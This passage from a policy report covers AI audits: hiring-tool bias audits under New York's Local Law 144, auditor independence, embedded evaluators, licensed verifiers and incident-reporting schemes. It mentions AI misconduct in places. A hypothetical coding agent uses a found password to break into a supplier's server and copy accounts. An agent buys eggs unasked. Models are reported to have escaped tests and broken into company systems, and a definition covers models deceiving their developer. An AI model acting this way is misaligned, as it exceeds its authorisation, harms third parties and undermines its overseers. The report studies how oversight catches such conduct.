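- Women: 132 ÷ 300 = 44%
- Impact ratio for women: 44 ÷ 50 = 0.88

For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum or require them to fix anything.

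The figure of 0.88 can also be misleading. Suppose 60 more people applied without stating their sex. If all 60 were women and none passed, the women's rate would be 132 ÷ 360, or about 37%, and the ratio would be 0.73. If all 60 were women and all passed, the ratio would be 1.07. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio doesn't show this uncertainty.

#### Which employers the law covers

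The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the screener's score 40% of the weight and an interview 35% has to commission an audit, but an employer using the same tool with those weights swapped does not. A rejected applicant would have no way of knowing which of the two they had applied to. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from a law firm that represents employers, confirms that companies can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the main part in the decision.

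The rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and typically neither they nor their auditors can see the model or its training data. Without that access, an auditor can still calculate an impact ratio but will struggle to explain what caused a bad result.

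#### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, as a job seeker would. The searches took place in October and November 2023 and lasted up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports wrote to employers asking for corrections.

The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had published an audit. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no report might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided its tool fell outside the definition, or might be hiding an audit. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that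 replied to the letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Not publishing may be cheaper, because the fine is at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a low ratio could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

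#### What the audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because that study's 386 ratios came from only 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each, and a single low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The later sample was also larger.

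Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex the auditor didn't know. Gerchick and colleagues did the same kind of calculation as in the example of the 60 extra applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if they assumed the worst for each group, and 28% if they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

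Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets an auditor use artificial test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case the auditor gave invented applicants random scores, which would make almost any tool look fair. Employers can also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise similar concerns about data reliability and the groups the law leaves out. Both work at Eticas, an audit firm that built software for the law's tests.

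#### The state's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, one of the busiest auditors under the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, as *Local Law 144 Statistics* reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints.

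The state's review identified possible violations, whereas the students' search could find only missing documents. The review made 13 recommendations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and the city has promised to look for violations more actively. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement from the department in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. More inspections should catch employers that ignore the law, but they won't affect an employer that gives the screener's score 35% of the weight and the interview 40%, because that employer has no duty to commission an audit.

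## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

New York City requires an independent audit of covered hiring tools, but the employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. If a vendor can switch auditors at any time, an auditor who reports a bad result may lose the next year's fee, and other vendors may hire a more lenient auditor.

This can distort an audit without anyone lying, because auditors make many judgement calls. In the earlier example, the women's impact ratio was 0.88 when the auditor left out 60 applicants of unknown sex, but could have been as low as 0.73. An auditor who wants to keep the client can report the first number, which is accurate, and omit the second.

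In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, complains that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, since government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, but the description fits most commercial audits. Rumman Chowdhury, who herself runs an evaluation company, Humane Intelligence, considers it "nearly impossible" at present to be a purely independent evaluator, according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI.

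### Donations, jobs and access

Fees are only one way a company can influence an evaluator. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had done no paid evaluations when it last updated its policy, and it received nothing from AI companies themselves in 2025. But its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control. Still, those holdings probably include shares in the donors' employers, so a damaging report could reduce how much the donors can give in future.

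AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded, raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. It is unclear whether such donations make an auditor more lenient or stricter, since employees who worry about their employer's safety practices have a good reason to fund its critics. According to The Decoder, Brundage says the employees who donated to AVERI "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

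Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is much more critical of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind one of the year's open letters. It argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders, board members and former employers. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. A METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. These ties don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong, and they are hard to avoid because many people who can test frontier models learned how at frontier companies.

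The forum has its own independence rules, a standard called AEF-1 that it published in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman lists several gaps in it:

- The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the evaluated company owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling it.
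- The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a critical report will cost it future access.

The first gap would be fairly easy to close with a cooling-off period, a set time when people can't move between an evaluator and a company it examines, though this small field would lose some of its most experienced people. The last gap is much harder. Nobody can run private tests on an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so a developer can punish a critical evaluator by withholding it, even one it has never paid.

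### What the proposed cures would fix

| Cure | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry funding | A company can't stop paying the one auditor that criticised it. | Someone impartial has to run the pool, and companies may still choose their auditors. |
| Public funding | The auditor doesn't depend on the industry's money. | Taxpayers pay, and politicians can cut the budget. |
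| Assignment by a third party | A company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. | The assigned auditor may know little about the product. |
| Rotation | An auditor can't count on keeping a client for decades, and its successor may notice its mistakes. | Each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning. |
| A right to publish | A company can't bury a bad result. | The two sides will argue about what is too sensitive to print. |
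| Liability for negligent audits | Careless approval becomes expensive for the auditor. | Fees rise, reports become more guarded, and small firms may leave. |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund with an independent manager, so that companies would not pay their assessors directly. This would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors fund something together. The AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran, is a precedent. Assessors would have to show red-teaming experience and good internal security, and would use approved methods that could change with the technology. The plan also calls for profession-wide rules and the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. However, companies would help write the eligibility rules, which would give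 them some influence over who can assess them.

A Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposes combining pooled fees with assignment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The screener's vendor would pay the clearinghouse and accept whichever auditor it sent, so the vendor could no longer reward a favourable report with next year's contract.

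The proposal's weak point is that audits would be voluntary. A vendor that expects a bad result could stay out and lose only whatever trust an audit would have earned. The proposal also assigns the examining to private auditors, on the argument that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, and an administration that pressured it could affect which auditor examines which company.

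There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who chooses and pays the auditor makes audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. In a trial published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The changes were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Pollution limits are also much more precise than any standard available to AI auditors.

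Rotation is another idea from financial auditing. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, while the EU generally requires the company to change audit firms after ten. Rotation would suit hiring tools, since many auditors can calculate an impact ratio. It would be harder to apply to frontier models because so few organisations can evaluate them that a developer required to keep changing evaluators might soon run out.

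Opinions differ most on liability. NTIA suggested in 2024 that independent evaluation may depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability and protecting others, perhaps researchers. That distinction makes sense because customers rely on the opinion an auditor sells, whereas a researcher who tests a product without a contract has made no commitment to anyone. Fathom warns that evaluators face open-ended risks, and that some will avoid the work, while it is unclear whether the evaluator, the developer or the deployer would be liable for a system that passes and then causes harm. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the profession needs specialist insurance. Limiting auditors' liability obviously benefits auditors, but it also benefits their clients' customers if nobody would otherwise offer audits.

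### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several frontier developers endorsed having outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic pledged to give these embedded evaluators the access its employees have, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Bak-Coleman points out that embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for a government regulator, while embedded evaluators come from private organisations that the developer invites in.

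The AI Evaluator Forum published its conditions for these arrangements on 18 September. There are five:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier companies can't own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them. No payment or reward can depend on the findings.
2. **More than one view.** Each company brings in several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
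3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. A company can ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have reasonable protection against lawsuits that punish them for unflattering conclusions, and can be confident that their funding will continue.
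5. **Access.** For the purposes of the evaluation, they can use the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. There are exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

The forum wants embedded evaluators to examine serious incidents and company practices as well as models. It also says the arrangement should add to public transparency and access for other researchers, not replace them.

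The third condition, a right to reach the board, is the most useful of the five. It would help when the managers who receive a bad finding also want to release the product. The time limit on redactions is sensible, but the letter doesn't give a number of days or name anyone to settle disputes. A developer could still argue that nearly every interesting detail is intellectual property.

The first condition forbids a fee that depends on the result, but it still allows the developer to pay a flat fee and decide whether to renew the contract. It also allows donations from a developer's employees; a ban on these would exclude Transluce. The fourth condition is meant to deal with lost funding. A pooled fund would satisfy it, but the forum leaves the mechanism open. None of the conditions covers who picks the evaluators.

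In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners, especially because nobody had forced the company to act, but argues that the agreements give assessors less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under an industry accord with the White House. The agreements meet the second condition because they involve several organisations. But OpenAI selected all of them, and if Mowshowitz is right about access, the agreements don't meet the fifth condition.

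In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's plan will produce meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that both companies are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while people still question the field's independence and the state of its science.

### Standards that an independent evaluator would use

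Even a completely independent evaluator can run a bad test. *Trust Needs Evidence*, the October letter from researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations, addresses part of this problem. According to Pielemeier, its signatories want shared standards so that evaluations are comparable across countries. At present, if a British evaluator found a model's safeguards adequate and an American one found them poor, a government reading both reports might not be able to tell whether the safeguards or the tests were different.

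The Center for Democracy & Technology is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, it warns of three ways a badly designed scheme for outside assessment could go wrong.

A narrow audit could miss the most important ways risks arise. For instance, an assessor who tests only a coding agent's underlying model might never see what happens when a customer gives the agent permission to delete files.

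It could also neglect the harms that affect people most, as New York's hiring law does by leaving out age. The center itself argues that the law's narrow scope kept it from changing employers' behaviour much.

Finally, a scheme could protect companies more than the public, because a certificate that impresses customers or a court is valuable to the company even if the assessment behind it was weak.

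In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in people with different expertise, compared with a purely internal review. Changing who pays the auditor can't solve two problems the center notes: it is notoriously difficult to build an evaluation that measures what it is supposed to measure, and there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

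### Independent verification organisations

Most of the remedies so far apply to one audit at a time. Some proposals would instead create a permanent class of licensed private examiners, called independent verification organisations. The Center for Democracy & Technology describes them as assessors that certify models against specific claims or requirements. A government would license or recognise these organisations, and they would examine the companies. The government would therefore need enough expertise to judge a few verifiers rather than to test every product.

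*Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*, published by Airia, which sells AI management software, describes a draft US framework under which state-licensed verifiers would audit large developers of foundation models twice a year. The verifiers could not have a direct business relationship with the developer. They would check whether it had met its obligations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would prove this. Such an audit could confirm that a developer has a reporting procedure without establishing that its models are safe.

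Under other proposals, verifiers would certify the AI system itself, and the certified company would get some legal protection. For example, under California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 with Fathom's support, the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers. In an early version, a developer could have used its certificate to defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill did not become law in 2025.

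How strong such protection is depends on its wording. Suppose a teenager's parents sue the maker of the companion chatbot, alleging that careless design contributed to their child's self-harm. Full immunity would end the case as soon as the company produced its certificate. Under a weaker rule, called a rebuttable presumption, the court would assume the company had taken reasonable care unless the parents proved otherwise. They could still win, for example by showing the company had hidden complaints from the verifier, but they would need internal records that are expensive to obtain.

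#### The case for protection

Certification costs money and may reveal problems, so a company needs a reason to volunteer. Legal protection is a strong one, particularly for a small firm that a single lawsuit could bankrupt. With it, companies also know in advance what reasonable care requires. Otherwise a developer may learn this only from a jury, years later, when it no longer sells the model. A specialist verifier could revise its requirements every few months, much faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

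Fathom also argues that companies buying AI systems can't currently rely on an evaluation as part of a legal defence, and that insurers have little basis for pricing the risk. Its *Congressional Briefing* argues for a marketplace that "rewards rigor" and connects assurance providers with customers who depend on their work.

#### Competing on leniency

The main objection is that the marketplace might reward lenient verifiers. Suppose two licensed verifiers charge the same price, but one passes 60% of the products it examines and the other passes 90%. A vendor seeking a certificate for its hiring tool has good reason to choose the more lenient verifier, even though an employer buying the tool should prefer a certificate from the stricter one.

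Without legal protection, a company would have a reason to avoid hiring a lenient verifier, because the certificate would lose much of its value if customers learned that the verifier approves almost anything. Legal protection weakens that reason, because the certificate would still help the company in court after customers stopped trusting it. Credit-rating agencies are a worrying precedent. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

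A licensing authority could respond by setting minimum requirements, repeating a sample of each verifier's tests, and revoking the licences of verifiers that pass bad products. The Gujarat trial suggests that repeat checks would help. But the government would need people who could repeat the tests, and private verification was meant to reduce its need for that expertise. Rare disasters are even harder to police this way, because a lenient verifier of frontier models could have a spotless record for years before anything went wrong.

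The authority could also assign verifiers, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests for auditors, so that verifiers couldn't win more business by being lenient. This seems the better answer, and it would keep some of the benefits of private expertise. It would reduce the competition that supporters of a marketplace hope will improve methods, but verifiers could still compete on quality if the authority gave more work to the accurate ones.

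Airia reports that the draft US framework would shield verifiers from civil liability for their conclusions, to attract firms to the work. Combining that shield with full immunity for certified companies would be a serious mistake. The teenager's parents could then recover damages from neither the certified company nor the verifier that wrongly certified it. If lawmakers want to protect the company, they should at least leave the verifier liable for negligence or make it pay into a compensation fund.

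### Who is competent to do the work

New duties will soon increase the demand for auditors. Illinois, for example, will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In 2024, NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* described a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the number of people ready to do the work. It recommended training more students in subjects such as applied statistics.

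The skills an auditor needs also tend to be spread across professions. Accountants and certifiers know how to gather evidence, stay sceptical of a client and take responsibility for a written opinion, while machine learning researchers know how models fail. An audit of the hiring screener would need both, along with someone who understands recruitment.

Brown told Fathom that clients looking for an auditor "can't really tell who's legitimate", and would build accreditation before anything else. Fathom reports that a large company that wants an evaluation currently calls one of a few well-known evaluators. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, wants accreditors to make sure that all auditors follow the same rules. Brown and Sullivan both work for firms that could benefit if accreditation became necessary, because it would keep some competitors out. But it would still help buyers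 who have no other way to judge an auditor's skill. The Federation of American Scientists would pair accreditation with funding for new firms, which would make it less of a barrier.

Accreditors need a standard to measure auditors against. The existing standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that examine a company's management procedures, so meeting it doesn't show that an auditor can test an agent. Brown calls agents the hardest systems to evaluate, because they can encounter so many situations that a repeatable test is very difficult to design. An auditor may have to test individual components and then judge whether the whole system is probably safe.

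The lack of standards also creates a conflict of interest separate from fees. Chowdhury told Fathom that she helps clients define what "good" means for their system "a hundred percent of the time". This is often necessary because, for example, no published standard specifies how distracting an AI assistant in a car may be. But an auditor who helps set the criteria and then decides whether the client has met them is partly judging her own work. Financial auditors face strict limits on this kind of self-review. A practical compromise for AI would be to have one firm help set the criteria and another do the audit, although a small vendor might not be able to afford both.

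It is hard to know how much demand for rigorous audits would exist without a legal requirement. Fathom says that companies using AI want independent assurance they can point to, and cites $37 billion of business spending on AI in 2025, though that figure covers purchases of AI rather than audits. *AI assessments* (2025), by the accounting firm EY and two accountancy bodies, also presents assessments as a way to increase confidence in AI, but EY sells assurance and the bodies represent people who do. New York's experience is less encouraging, since some clients paid for hiring audits and then declined to publish them.

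Better evidence would come from people who lose money when an audit is wrong. An employer might refuse to buy an unaudited screening tool, or an insurer might charge the tool's vendor more. The Decoder reports that pressure from business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits even without a government mandate. Insurers seem more promising than customers because they pay claims when a certified product fails, so they would have a reason to find out which auditors are too lenient.

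## Incident reporting: what must be reported, to whom and how soon

An insurer can't price the risk of a coding agent without knowing how often such agents cause damage, and an audit won't supply that figure. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, draws a comparison with aviation, where governments collect accident reports and can work out the risk of flying per mile. He expects that without such statistics, people will blame even the most responsible AI company for harm done by the least responsible one.

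### What counts as an incident

As of July 2025, there was no universally accepted definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The best-known attempt is the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). In *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, the trade association techUK recommended it to British companies as preparation for new reporting duties. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, compares the OECD's definition with three others. It records a closed meeting of 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025.

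| Term | Definition | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| AI incident | An event or circumstance in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | OECD |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" | OECD |
| Serious AI hazard | One that "could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or AI disaster" | OECD, as quoted by techUK |
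| Near miss | An event that "could have but did not ultimately result in harm" | *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* |
| Incident | An "alleged harm or near-harm event" involving an AI system | AI Incident Database |
| Serious incident | An incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Act |
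| Critical safety incident | Theft of a frontier model or loss of control over it that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 |

Suppose an update makes the hiring screener reject everyone who leaves out a graduation year. If the vendor finds the fault before release, it is a hazard. If a recruiter notices the strange rankings after release but before rejecting anyone, it is a near miss, which the OECD would also call a hazard. Once employers have turned down older applicants because of the fault, it is an incident, and probably a serious one under the EU's definition, because EU law forbids age discrimination in hiring. California's law would not cover the fault at any stage.

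Participants at the Athens Roundtable identified three ways these definitions differ. Some require proven damage, while others also include warning signs. Some cover only malfunctions, while others also include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as fraud with a faked video. Some cover only single events, while others also include slow, widespread effects such as job losses.

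The last disagreement matters for the screener because age bias usually builds up over thousands of applications rather than in a single event. A duty to report "events" fits an agent that deletes a database much better than a tool that passes slightly too few older applicants. A rule for the screener would need a numerical trigger, such as a month in which the ratio of pass rates fell below the vendor's own minimum of 0.80.

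Definitions can also be so wide that they cover cases too minor to be worth a regulator's time. Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. Read literally, the OECD's wording could make that an incident, since the user lost a few dollars of property.

### Whether companies should have to report near misses

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* would leave near misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum argues that broad reporting duties would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. It also says companies would share fewer early warnings with one another if each warning could create a legal duty to report.

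The Future Society similarly recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that compulsory reporting should include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that frontier developers report near misses too. Reporting would also cover what models do during training, testing and internal use. Kara has the stronger argument for frontier developers, because there are few enough of them for a regulator to read their reports, and a regulator would most want advance warning of the worst accidents. The Forum's warning about noise is more convincing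 for the many ordinary businesses that use AI.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published the most detailed industry proposal, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) counts more than 120 organisations in the alliance. The draft invites AI developers, deployers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part.

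Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples is repairing a customer's billing software. It finds a password in a file, uses it to enter a supplier's server, and copies a list of accounts. If the agent's developer belonged to SAFE, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. **Detection.** The developer's monitoring flags the connection, or the supplier notices an intruder. If neither happens, there is nothing to report.
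2. **Threshold.** Members must report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They must also report certain near misses.
3. **Evidence.** The developer preserves the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its use of tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved.
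4. **Notice to those affected.** The developer tells the supplier as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of their data.
5. **Confidential report.** The developer sends SAFE an initial report within four business days.
6. **Review.** Participants examine the model, its safeguards and tools, the monitoring, the people in charge and the supply chain. They look for failures that have also appeared in other reports.
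7. **Publication.** The developer publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate, and provides an update on its repairs within 90 days.
8. **Lessons.** SAFE recommends controls to the rest of the industry and may publish tests or detection rules that other companies can run.

The reporting threshold is good because it depends on what the system did. Under the draft, an agent's belief that its environment was simulated "may explain an incident" but doesn't cancel the duty to report it. Otherwise a developer could cite that belief to avoid reporting almost any break-in during testing.

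The publication step is weaker. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft's exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company could use "legal" to justify withholding most embarrassing facts. *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article by Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN Development Programme official, proposes a stricter rule. Individual reports would stay confidential, but the lessons would be public. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct mistakes and point out dangers, but it could not be the only judge of whether publication was safe.

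SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Accascina once used that system after misunderstanding an air traffic controller and crossing a corner of restricted airspace. The report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA protected the pilot's identity, and filing promptly gave the pilot limited immunity for an unintended violation. The participating organisations would run SAFE themselves, and government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". Axios found no formal protection for companies that disclose damaging details.

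The comparison is also flawed because NASA's system collects near misses and small mistakes, and its immunity doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators can demand evidence. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent, which has access to everything the agent does, could serve as its flight recorder. But investigators use flight recorders mainly for accidents. SAFE would therefore use a procedure that aviation reserves for less serious events to handle real break-ins, with the kind of evidence accident investigators use.

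A more immediate problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, although their models had escaped tests and broken into other companies' systems shortly before the draft appeared. Both companies sell access to closed models, and they may hesitate to send their most embarrassing records to a group with a commercial interest in promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "closed AI blocked essential forensics" after the Hugging Face break-in and that an open-weight model helped contain it. Huang gave this as the reason for founding the alliance.

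*AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, lists SAFE as a request for comments, so the deadlines could change. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback". That is a modest achievement, because the draft is voluntary and the two best-known frontier developers haven't joined it.

### Sharing among frontier developers

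In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of frontier AI developers, signed a narrower agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum has piloted it with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving a safeguard or planning for incidents.

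The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an index that rates AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The arrangement may well help one developer block an attack that another has already seen. But it offers little to a hospital deciding whether to trust an agent with its records, because the hospital doesn't receive the information.

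### What The Future Society wants from governments

The Athens participants thought companies had poor incentives to report anything. Disclosure can damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits and attract regulators. Heavy penalties would make companies hide more, while purely voluntary schemes would miss serious harms. Compulsory reports could also turn into paperwork that nobody learns from. The recommendations don't represent a consensus of the 36 experts, but they drew notable support in the discussions. The main ones concern:

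- **Shared learning.** Governments would create antitrust safe harbours, so that competitors could exchange details of incidents and fixes without risking a competition case. Trusted intermediaries would pass on reports in anonymous or combined form, as similar bodies do in cybersecurity.
- **Causes and repairs.** Companies would investigate both the model's behaviour and their own operations, and would report what they had changed to prevent a repetition.
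- **Tracing systems.** Governments would require public registration of AI systems in high-stakes uses, including who developed and deployed each one. Investigators often can't tell which system was involved in an incident or where else it is running.
- **Preparation.** Companies would hold regular drills and install circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit.
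- **Expert regulators.** Government AI safety institutes understand the technology but can't enforce anything, and the regulators that can enforce rules often lack technical staff. The Future Society wants formal links between the two.

The recommendation on tracing deserves more attention. Contracts often stop a developer and a deployer from seeing each other's data, which makes it easier for each to blame the other after an accident. Even an honest incident report from only one of them would probably be incomplete.

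The Future Society concedes that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". Drills and circuit breakers would do more to limit an accident in progress than a report due two weeks later. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond.

### The OECD's reporting form

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal set out a form that any country could use. They collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD site on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others, for a total of 29.

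The compulsory questions in an incident report cover seven items, which are a title, a description, the AI system's connection with the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Severity has five main levels, from hazard to disaster. The optional questions cover matters such as the number of people affected, the system's autonomy and any action the company has taken.

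Oddly, the compulsory questions don't include the name of the AI system or the organisation that developed or deployed it. Making these optional suits a rejected job applicant, who may not know which tool an employer used. But a report from a developer that doesn't name its own product is close to useless for accountability. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more questions compulsory, and an authority that receives reports from companies should start with these two.

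Anyone can fill in the form, including an affected person, which is its main advantage over SAFE. But it only standardises the content of a report. The OECD leaves each country to set the deadline, choose the recipient and decide how a company should repair the problem. If countries adopted the form, a regulator in Brazil could compare its screening cases with those in Italy without reclassifying every one.

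### Europe's Article 73

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the company establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company can file an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that would spoil the evidence.

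Staged reporting largely resolves one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections, that short deadlines force companies to guess at causes. A company can report what happened and who was affected within days, then explain the cause once it has found it.

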